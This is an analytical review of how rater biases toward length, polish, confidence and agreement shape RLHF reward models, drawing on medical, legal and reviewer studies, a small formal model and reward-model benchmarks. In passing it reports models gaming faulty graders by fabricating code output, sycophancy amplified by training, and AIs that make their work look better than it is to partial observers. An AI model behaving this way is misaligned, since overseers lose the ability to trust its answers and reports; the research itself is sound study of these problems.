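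The evaluators preferred the physicians' answers even though ChatGPT's were longer, with a median of 186 words against 77. However, they recognised ChatGPT's answer almost every time, and all three had co-written the paper. Believing that an AI wrote a text can by itself lower its rating. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students gave two documents an average of 4.69 for correctness when they were labelled as human-written and 4.21 when they were labelled as AI-written. Some of the agreement in Hannover may therefore reflect a shared distrust of chatbots, although such a one-sided preference probably has more to do with the answers themselves.

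In a study of inflammatory bowel disease, *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three specialists and three patients compared answers to 263 questions from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with answers from a patient handbook, most of which doctors had written. Together they preferred ChatGPT in 48.4% of 1,578 choices. Neither group saw a significant difference in overall quality, and both found ChatGPT's answers more complete. Specialists scored the handbook's answers higher on accuracy, while patients scored ChatGPT's higher.

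The ratings of overall quality alone would suggest that these patients could stand in for specialists. The split on accuracy is not firm evidence against that. The specialists' preference for the doctors had a p-value of 0.02, and the team treated a p-value of 0.03 elsewhere as not significant because it had run many tests. The sample was also very small, with only three patients, all university-educated. The handbook came from a foundation and a hospital to which some of the researchers belonged, so the specialists may have recognised its advice.

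*StudentBench* (2026), a study of AI tutors for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools, found that students' and experts' judgments of the tutors tended to agree. Students could dispute a tutor's answer to a practice problem, and tutors whose practice problems experts preferred tended to draw fewer disputes, with a rank correlation of 0.71 for the quantitative part and 0.77 for the whole exam. A dispute shows that a student disagreed with an answer, not that the answer was wrong, and the correlation compares whole tutors, so students could still have been wrong about many individual answers.

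### Specialists who preferred the chatbot

In a study by Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), raters with degrees in the relevant field preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones 80.7% of the time. The 698 questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and each human answer was the top-voted reply. The team told GPT-4 to match the length of each human answer, and the answers averaged about 100 words. GPT-4's answers weren't longer, so length doesn't explain the preference.

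The team hired three expert raters per field through Prolific, requiring only that they be aged 22 to 32 and have an undergraduate or graduate degree in the subject. On a small set of shared questions, their agreement about which answer was better averaged 0.36. It ranged from 0.01 in physics, where the choice seems to have depended almost entirely on the rater, to 0.59 in law.

Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that people prefer fluent text, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4's answers were better. GPT-4 had the better overall score in all seven fields, but using that score to explain the preference is partly circular, because it combines the preference itself with four scores based on errors the raters marked in both answers. If all five parts count equally, the preference alone gives GPT-4 a lead of about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raters may also mark fewer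 errors in an answer they already like.

Factual mistakes probably didn't decide most of the choices, since both kinds of answer scored high on factuality. Raters complained more about missing information and unhelpful references. GPT-4 invented web links, and the human answers wandered off topic. When explaining their choices, raters also mentioned clarity, conciseness and ease of understanding, which are reasonable things to want from a simple explanation. A popular Reddit answer is also a modest standard to beat. GPT-4 may well have written better answers and also benefited from its style, but the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

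A study of law professors gives stronger evidence that AI answers can be better. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors wrote and answered 40 questions that contract law students might ask, then judged 2,918 anonymous comparisons between human and AI answers. They preferred the AI's answer 75.33% of the time, and flagged 3.53% of AI answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers.

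Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that the team matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure. The human answers came from people who teach the subject. The professors preferred the AI answers, and their responses to a separate question about harm also favored the AI. They could still have missed the same persuasive error in both tasks, but without evidence of such errors, it would be a mistake to treat their preference as a bias.

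### Experts and padded text

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues used NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to test whether experts reward length for its own sake. They padded ten reviews of submitted papers by repeating the review's summary, copying in the paper's abstract or writing out the form's headings as sentences. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

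The team then asked 458 of the conference's reviewers and meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewers) to each rate one review of a paper close to their own field. Each person saw either the original or the padded version, chosen at random. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale. If one rating of each version were picked at random, the padded version's rating would be higher about 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

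Scores for coverage rose the most, by 0.83 on a 5-point scale, although the padding added no new content. Even scores for the reviewer's understanding of the paper rose by 0.25. This resembles the experiments in which longer explanations made lay people more confident in a chatbot's answer. But nobody in the NeurIPS experiment saw both versions, and a side-by-side comparison would have made the repetition easier to notice.

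In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians asked their own medical questions and chose between answers from two anonymous chatbots. The site had collected 1,571 choices by November 2025, but clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of them. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy.

The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. But length had no significant effect once the team adjusted for formatting and for which models wrote the answers. Clinicians tended to choose answers with more bold text and fewer lists. Adjusting for style barely changed the models' ratings (ratings with and without the adjustment correlated at 0.96), so formatting may have influenced individual choices without greatly changing which models did well.

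Clinicians made half of their choices in 55 seconds or less. Two answers of typical length total roughly 1,300 words, which take about five minutes to read. Many clinicians must have skimmed, unless they had read the answers while the chatbots were still writing them. A doctor who skims may notice the wrong drug but is unlikely to look up a dose. Wu and colleagues had no separate ratings of correctness, and they warn that persuasive wrong answers could have won too often.

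### Clinicians' choices compared with their own safety scores

In a larger study, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026), more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 blinded choices between answers from 13 language models. They also scored answers from −2 to 2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A negative score meant a clinically important failure.

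The paper defines two rates. The safety contradiction rate is the share of choices in which the clinician scored the chosen answer lower than the rejected one. It was 4.0% for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy. The safety non-informativeness rate is the share in which the chosen answer scored no higher, which includes ties. It was 46.0% for harmlessness and 39.0% for accuracy. The two rates come from the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, and together they give the full split:

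| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

These figures reflect better on clinicians than the paper's title does. When the two answers differed in harmlessness, clinicians chose the more harmless one 93% of the time, and the equivalent figure for accuracy was 97%. Most of the "non-informative" choices were ties, which don't show that clinicians ignored safety, since it makes sense to choose the clearer of two equally harmless answers. But a preference label from such a pair contains no information about harmlessness, and someone who sees only the label can't tell which pairs were ties.

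The close match between choices and scores may also be partly artificial. The same clinician supplied both, and may have adjusted one to fit the other. An error the clinician overlooked would affect neither.

Elhassan and colleagues then tested which information best predicted the choices. They used a measure of fit that is 0 for a prediction no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one.

| Information used to predict the choice | Fit |
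|---|---|
| Scores for harmlessness and accuracy | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Whether the answer refused or urged escalation | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

The paper concludes that length, clarity and completeness, which it calls "surface" features, slightly outweigh safety. The label is misleading for completeness, which clinicians rated themselves and which takes medical knowledge to judge. Only length is plainly visible without reading the content, and the paper doesn't separate the contribution of length from that of the other two. The comparison therefore can't show that appearance mattered more to clinicians than safety.

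The two groups of features also overlap heavily. Safety scores alone give a fit of 0.551, and adding all the other features raises it by only 0.18. Answers that clinicians considered safe evidently tended to seem clear and complete to them too.

The paper's claim about whole models has weaker support. The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between how much clinicians preferred a model and how often its answers failed on harmlessness, and presents this as evidence that preference and safety diverge. The direction of the relationship is unclear. If the calculation used preference strength, the negative correlation would mean that preferred models failed less often, contrary to the paper's argument. If it used ranks, with 1 for the most preferred model, preferred models failed more often. Neither reading fits the paper's own table of 12 models, where preference strength and failure rate correlate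 at only about −0.06.

Even a clear correlation wouldn't have settled the matter, because the models answered different questions. Five of them interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians found accuracy failures in 86.9% of the ECG answers, compared with 0.3% of endocrinology answers. Those five models had overall accuracy failure rates between 26% and 42%, while the other seven had rates between 0% and 18%.

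A model's failure rate therefore depends heavily on how many hard questions it received. Its preference score depends much less on this, since each choice compares two answers to the same question. A model could win most of its ECG comparisons by being wrong slightly less often than its rivals. It would then have a high preference score but look dangerous next to a model that had answered only easy questions. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and caution against reading their table as a safety ranking.

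As a remedy, they propose reversing any label whose chosen answer scored lower on harmlessness or accuracy. In the comparisons with complete data, this would change at most about 6% of labels, and it would not resolve the ties.

### A quick choice and a checked verdict

Expert judgments of an idea can change a great deal once the idea has been carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out research ideas proposed by either an AI model or a human expert. Expert reviewers scored the ideas before the projects began, and experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones.

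*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the researchers spent about 100 hours on each idea, and that overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the AI's ideas and 0.63 for the human ones. Expert reviewers who judged the ideas on paper, without experimental results, expected the AI's ideas to be more effective (6.00 against 4.83). A second group of experts, who could see the results, rated the AI's ideas slightly less effective (4.13 against 4.78), although this difference was not significant.

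Few raters can spend 100 hours on an answer, but the way a study asks them to judge it can also prompt more checking. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judged a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. A structured list of possible errors appeared to help them notice missing tables, figures and sections that they might otherwise have overlooked. Several also said that wordy answers made the relevant information harder to find, so length can make an answer harder for experts to check as well as more impressive.

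Experts disagree even when they grade carefully. When 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, the agreement between one professor's grades and the others' was only 0.58, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers. The clinicians in the study by Elhassan and colleagues agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness. Even a careful verdict from one specialist is therefore an unreliable expert reference, and several specialists working to a written standard would provide a better one.

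Whether lay raters appear to agree with experts can depend on which expert judgment is used as the reference. Suppose a patient and a doctor each spend a minute comparing two answers about a medicine, and both choose the more detailed one. The doctor then looks up the recommended dose, finds that the detailed answer doubles it, and changes the verdict. The patient agreed with the doctor's first verdict but, judged against the second, preferred a dangerous answer. A developer who hires doctors but gives them the same one-minute comparison would get the same bad label from the doctor as from the patient.

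## What lay rating errors predict about a reward model

A small formal model can show when raters' mistakes cancel out in a reward model, when they persist and when they do harm. All its numbers are invented to illustrate the logic, so they are not estimates of how often real raters make mistakes.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a rater gives each answer a private score:

score = b_c × correctness + b_s × polish

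Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Polish combines surface features, such as formatting and assertiveness, into one number, which is 0 for a plain answer. The weights b_c and b_s measure how strongly correctness and polish affect the rater's choices. The rater chooses between two answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these scores as the rewards.

In the Python example, the right answer was a plain line of code and the wrong one was well presented. Suppose the wrong answer has a polish of 1.5.

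| Rater | b_c | b_s | Score of right, plain answer | Score of wrong, polished answer | Chooses the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 45% |
| Expert | 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 90% |
| Careless but unbiased | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 70% |

The careless rater makes only random label errors, while the lay rater also makes a systematic one by giving weight to polish. If the two answers were equally polished, the lay rater would choose the right one 73% of the time, slightly more often than the careless rater. The lay rater does worse only when the wrong answer is more polished, and chooses it more than half the time once its lead in polish exceeds 1.25 units (b_c divided by b_s). For the expert, the lead would have to exceed 6 units.

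### Why more raters don't remove a shared error

Suppose three lay raters judge the Python pair independently and decide by majority vote. If each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For lay raters this is 42.5%, which is worse than a single lay rater. For careless raters, voting raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. With 101 raters, a lay majority would be right about 16% of the time and a careless majority almost always.

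*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports this reversal in real data. Students labeled images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and majority votes missed more as the number of votes rose from one to seven. In most other conditions, individuals were right more than half the time, so voting reduced errors even though the students shared a bias.

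Developers can also train on every individual label instead of on majority votes. A reward model that fits the lay labels exactly then scores the wrong answer 0.2 higher than the right one, no matter how many raters contribute. Training on majority votes of three would widen the gap to 0.3.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) derives a similar result for a different bias, a possible shift in raters' preferences under stressful working conditions. If the shift changes the probability of a choice by δ in a fraction *f* of the labels, the overall probability changes by *f* × δ, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce that change. Raters who share working conditions may also make correlated judgments. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 such raters provide as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average less precise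 but doesn't change the size of the bias.

The same arithmetic gives a more encouraging result for groups that mix experts and lay raters. If experts supplied just over 11% of the individual labels for the Python pair and lay raters supplied the rest, most labels would favour the right answer. But if the wrong answer had a polish of 3 instead of 1.5, experts would have to supply about 49% to get the same result.

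Random errors do less damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomised scored 0.804 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank better answers above worse ones. This was close to its score with clean labels. It still scored 0.757 with 50% randomised, and fell to 0.532, near the 0.5 expected from guessing, only when all labels were randomised. Randomising labels shrinks the gap between two answers' rewards but doesn't reverse it.

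In the same experiments, consistently shifted ratings did little harm. If a rater scores every answer one point too high, the error cancels out when developers compare two of that rater's scores. The harmful errors are those that favour one kind of answer over another.

Software can sometimes identify unreliable raters. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that also learns a trust value for each rater and reverses the labels of those who are consistently wrong. In tests with simulated raters, the method worked when reliable raters were in the majority. It would help little with the lay raters in the example. They all share the bias and are usually right when polish is equal, so the model would assign them a high trust value.

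*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes another method, which asks people for both an answer and a guess at how others will answer, then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. According to MIT, this made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across subjects that included general knowledge and medical diagnoses. The method still needs some informed raters. A rater who knows Python, for example, might well predict that others will choose the polished but wrong answer, and the method would use that prediction, which a majority vote ignores.

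### When a bias towards polish does harm

The table shows how a reward model that copies the lay rater's weights would score four possible answers to the Python question. The last column shows the scores from a model that copies the expert's weights instead.

| Answer | Lay reward | Expert reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, polished | 2.2 | 3.75 |
| Wrong, polished | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Right, plain | 1.0 | 3.0 |
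| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0 |

Both reward models rank the right, polished answer first. If the chatbot can produce such an answer, training it on the lay reward improves both its presentation and its accuracy. The models differ in which answer they rank second, and this matters when the only right answer available is plain. In that case, the lay reward is 1.2 for the wrong, polished answer and 1.0 for the right, plain one.

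Hard questions are one place to expect this. A chatbot that rarely solves a problem may produce a few correct but clumsy attempts among many fluent wrong ones. Raters are also less likely to recognise the right answer to a hard question, which amounts to a lower b_c, so polish has more influence on which answer they prefer.

The problem also arises when an honest answer has to express doubt. Suppose a user asks whether a new drug is safe during pregnancy, and no study has included pregnant women. The accurate answer is that nobody knows yet. A chatbot could add headings to that answer, but couldn't make the answer sound certain without making it false. If raters reward assertiveness, a confident "yes" or "no" has an advantage that writing the accurate answer better can't fully remove.

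An experiment with automatic grading supports the idea that the harm from rewarding a feature depends on what accompanies it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on arithmetic problems with deliberately faulty graders. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. The team then made a grader accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", one model learned to open its answers with it but still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors. When the word was "python", the model began to write code and make up the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

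Egashira and colleagues attribute the outcomes to how common the rewarded pattern was at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. The grader's initial error rate predicted the outcomes poorly. By analogy, rewarding polish should do relatively little harm on topics where polished answers are usually right, and much more where they are usually wrong. The size of these effects doesn't carry over, though, because giving full marks to any answer that contains a certain word is a far cruder fault than a rater's mild preference.

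Training can also tolerate only a limited share of random errors, and that limit differs between models. Gupta and Joshi report that one model still reached 72% on a mathematics test when the grader reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without errors, but that another model collapsed when the grader reversed 30% of its verdicts.

### What optimisation adds

Developers can use a reward model to train the chatbot, or to pick the best-scoring of several answers the chatbot generates. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses both methods. The paper is about sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but its results on optimisation hold for any trait, including being polished but wrong.

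In the standard form of RLHF, the language model maximises its reward minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. At the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. A trait becomes more common if the answers that have it also have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than the others. Under weak pressure, it is enough that their average reward is higher.

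The table applies this formula to the lay rewards. In the middle column, half of the chatbot's initial answers are right and plain, and half are wrong and polished. In the last column, 1% are right and polished, 49% are right and plain, and 50% are wrong and polished.

| Optimisation pressure β | Wrong answers, if no right answer is polished | Wrong answers, if 1% are right and polished |
|---|---|---|
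| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 54% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 73% | 23% |
| 10 | 88% | Under 1% |

When no right answer is polished, a reward advantage of only 0.2 eventually makes the wrong answer dominant. When a few right answers are polished, wrong answers become slightly more common at first and then nearly disappear, because strong optimisation favours the rare answer with a reward of 2.2. Shapira and colleagues prove that rare answers with high rewards can reverse the direction of change in this way. The reversal can also favour wrong answers, since a wrong answer with a polish of 3 would get a reward of 2.4, more than the right, polished one.

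Selecting the best of several answers depends only on how their rewards rank, so a tiny gap in reward matters as much as a large one. Suppose a chatbot gives the right, plain answer 90% of the time and the wrong, polished one 10% of the time, and the wrong one earns a slightly higher lay reward. If developers generate 16 answers and keep the one with the highest lay reward, they will keep a wrong one 81% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the 16 is wrong. Real rewards vary more within each kind of answer, which would weaken the effect.

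Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, a model that fully maximises the reward without any penalty gives only that answer, even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. A narrow majority for a wrong answer would then have the same result as a unanimous preference for it.

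Wrong answers can win most comparisons, however, and still have a lower average reward than right ones. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues depends on the average of the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of the two choices, which gives extra weight to one-sided results. Suppose raters prefer each of nine wrong answers to a right one 60% of the time, but choose a tenth, which contains an obvious blunder, only 1% of the time. The wrong answers win 54% of all comparisons, yet their average reward is about 0.09 lower than the right answer's. Weak optimisation would make wrong answers as a group slightly rarer, although the nine convincing ones would become more common relative to the right answer.

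Shapira and colleagues also tested their prediction on sycophancy with small public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with a false belief had the higher average reward. Keeping the best-scoring answer increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

Optimisation can exploit what raters can't see as well as what they like. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that when evaluators observe only part of an AI's behaviour, RLHF favours whatever looks best to them. As a result, the AI makes its work look better than it is, sacrifices quality to make good work more visible, or does both. A lay rater who sees the whole answer but can't judge its content is in a similar position, although the proof doesn't cover that case directly.

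### Assumptions that could fail

The predictions assume that the reward model learns the same weights the raters use. It may learn the weight on polish more easily, since polish is easier to detect than correctness. If it couldn't detect correctness at all on some topic, it would score equally polished right and wrong answers the same, so a wrong answer could be chosen even when a right, polished one exists. But a reward model can be more accurate than its raters where their errors are random.

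They also assume experts' labels are better. A b_c of 3 describes an expert who recognises the error, and recognising it may require looking something up. The clinicians who chose between long medical answers in under a minute, and the NeurIPS reviewers who gave higher scores to padded reviews, may have had weights closer to the lay ones.

Finally, they assume that the people in the human studies resemble paid raters. Paid raters have instructions and practice, but they may have less time or less interest in the question. Who is in the group can matter a lot. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

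The 45% is also a pessimistic choice, since the rough estimates from the Purdue and medical studies ranged from 54% to 76%. But even when raters average above 50%, most of them can still choose wrongly on some questions. For example, raters who were right 70% of the time on half the questions and 44% of the time on the other half would average 57%. Optimisation could then improve answers to the first half and worsen answers to the second.

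### Predictions that evidence could refute

If lay raters' errors affect reward models in the way described, several results should follow:

1. A reward model trained on lay labels should give a higher score to the more polished of two answers with the same content. Equal scores would mean that the bias doesn't reach the reward model.
2. Its ranking errors should be concentrated in pairs where the wrong answer is more polished. Errors that were just as common when the right answer was more polished would look random.
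3. More labels from similar raters should leave the bias about the same size, while labels from people who check the content should reduce it.
4. Optimisation should raise lay approval more than correctness. Correctness could still improve on questions that the chatbot can already answer well, but should stall or fall where its right answers are rare, plain or hedged.
5. Chatbots should express less doubt after training, even on questions they often get wrong.
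6. Labels from the person who asked the question should produce more agreement with false beliefs than labels from someone else. Shapira and colleagues propose this as a conjecture, because a user who holds a false belief may prefer the answer that shares it.

If a reward model prefers long or confident answers, lay raters are not necessarily the cause, since specialists and AI judges may have the same preference. The most informative test would be to train two reward models on the same pairs of answers, one with quick lay labels and one with labels from specialists who had time to check the answers.

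## Tests of what existing reward models prefer

A reward model can score any answer, so researchers can test it by giving it two answers and seeing which scores higher. If the answers have the same content and differ in one surface feature, the test shows whether that feature affects the reward. If the answers are equally polished and only one is correct, the test shows whether the model detects the error. The hardest comparison is between a correct but plain answer and a wrong but polished one, as in the Python example.

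A longer or more technical answer can deserve a higher score, since the additions may help the reader. Researchers therefore compare the scores with human ratings of the same pairs of answers or with a known right answer. Most test public reward models, because companies rarely release the ones they use to train their chatbots.

### Rewritten answers judged by reward models and people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) tested five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer without changing anything else, and rewrote that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

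Four public reward models scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and the team used the majority choice. Prolific workers judged the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions required knowledge of language-processing research.

| Added feature | Reward models chose the altered answer | People chose the altered answer |
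|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

The reward models chose the longer and the more technical answers about twice as often as people did. They also disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. If the models' choices were unrelated to people's, the rates in the table would lead to disagreement on about 49% of them. The reward models therefore seem to have learned nothing about when people accept jargon and when they dislike it.

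Lay raters' biases can't be the whole cause of these preferences. A reward model that had copied the preferences of the workers in this test would have favoured the shorter, plainer answer. But the workers may have been more careful than the people who label training data. They had to justify each choice in writing and received $1 for about four minutes' work on a single pair. The reward models had also learned from other people's labels, so the team examined 2,500 pairs from the training data.

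In pairs where only one answer had a list-like structure, the training label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. The labels could well have taught the reward models to favour lists, which the test raters also liked. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, so the reward models were closer to their training labels than to the test raters. Jargon may often accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, whereas the rewriting added it without new content.

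Length is harder to explain, because its correlation with the training labels was about the same as with the choices of the test raters, who mostly picked the shorter version. The average correlation across all five features was −0.12 with people's choices in the test and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The paper calls the training labels human, but some of the datasets they come from were built partly with AI models, so the labels don't purely reflect what raters like.

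The choice of training pairs also matters. The team added 1,500 pairs in which GPT-4o had made the rejected answer longer, vaguer or heavier in jargon. These pairs kept the original labels, so nobody had to judge the answers again. Further training on them cut the reward models' preference for the longer answer from 60.1% to 45.2%, and their preference for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%. Scores on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%. The old data apparently contained too few pairs in which a long or technical answer was rejected.

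Reward models can also undervalue responses that lay people like. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated responses to potentially harmful requests. Responses that gave general information without usable details drew less than half as many negative reactions as flat refusals, but six reward models undervalued them. The disagreement may be partly deliberate, because people also liked full compliance with malicious requests, which developers don't want to reward.

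### When the wrong answer has the better style

RM-Bench tests reward models on answers that vary in both correctness and style. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it as having about 1,330 questions on chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with three versions of a right answer and three of a wrong one. Of each three, one is concise, one is detailed plain text, and one is detailed and formatted with features such as headings and lists. For safety questions, the right answer may be a refusal. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per question.

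The benchmark sorts comparisons into three groups. In "Easy" comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, in "Normal" ones the styles match, and in "Hard" ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that a reward model should do well on all three if it responds to substance. Random guessing would score 50%.

Liu and colleagues published scores for older reward models alongside their own Skywork-Reward-V2 series:

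| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

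All the reward models tested did worst when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. In that case, two of the older models ranked the wrong answer first more than half the time. This is the pattern predicted for reward models that give weight to polish.

Converting accuracy to log-odds allows a rough comparison of the effects of style and correctness. For the Gemma model, 71.9% accuracy with matching styles corresponds to log-odds of 0.94. The log-odds rose by 1.14 when the right answer had the more elaborate style and fell by 1.26 when the wrong answer had it, so style counted for slightly more than correctness. For the model in the last row, the log-odds start at 3.44 and shift by only 0.26 and 0.78. The comparison is rough because it treats the share of questions a model ranks correctly as its chance of being right on a typical question.

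The last row is an experimental model that Liu and colleagues trained on the curated data plus millions of discarded pairs whose labels they reversed. Its average of 96.0% leaves little room for improvement. Later systems don't necessarily score as high. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reports 91.5% for its best version, compared with 92.8% for the standard Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

RM-Bench remains difficult for some smaller models. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that write out their criteria before choosing an answer, and the best scored 75.7% in their November comparison. RM-Bench varies only the detail and formatting of answers, so a reward model can do well on it and still favour answers that sound confident or agree with the user.

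### Agreement with the user

An early test, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), used the reward model Anthropic had trained for its chatbot Claude 2. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They compared truthful replies with persuasive replies that agreed with the user. To make the agreeable replies as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

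The Claude 2 reward model preferred a reply that agreed with the user's misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. A bare correction gives no explanation, so this figure doesn't separate the effect of truth from the effect of detail. When the truthful reply also explained the mistake, the model usually preferred it, but still preferred the agreeable reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

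The team also had five crowd workers without internet access compare each agreeable reply with the truthful explanation. The workers tended to choose the truth, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's belief, so the experiment doesn't show how often a person who held the misconception would prefer agreement.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for the source of this preference in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's human preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose an answer. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

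The same reward model favoured agreeable replies less when the conversation included a user's request for truthful answers, so it must have had some information about truth that it normally gave too little weight. For its training labels, people had judged helpfulness and an AI had judged harmlessness.

Later work narrows the claim that human raters reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average than rejected ones. But ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Raters aren't wrong to reward agreement with a correct statement, although a reward model might also reward agreement with false ones.

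### Stated confidence and hedging

Two 2024 studies tested whether reward models favour answers that sound sure. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score to the end of each answer. They compared two copies of each answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad.

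Raters probably did not teach the models this preference directly, because, as Leng and colleagues point out, preference datasets generally contain no such confidence scores. The reward models must have extended a preference learned from other text. Leng and colleagues also changed the preference by further training on artificial pairs that rewarded high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. After this training, the reward model favoured low confidence on answers that raters had rejected.

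In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared a reward model with its own training labels. They had a model from the OpenAssistant project score short, differently phrased responses to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" −1.86. The advantage came from leaving out doubt rather than claiming certainty, as in the Purdue study's language analysis.

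The labels showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, and raters preferred hedged texts to plain ones 9% less often, which is close to an even split. But by the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between the reward model's average scores for plain and hedged statements corresponds to choosing the plain statement 99.7% of the time.

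This comparison exaggerates how much the reward model amplified the bias. The capital-city test used short, artificial responses that differed almost only in the hedge. Raters of the training texts compared full answers that differed in many other ways, so they may barely have noticed one "perhaps". Even so, a slight tendency in the labels seems to have become a strong penalty in the reward model.

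### Newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove some of these biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues used.

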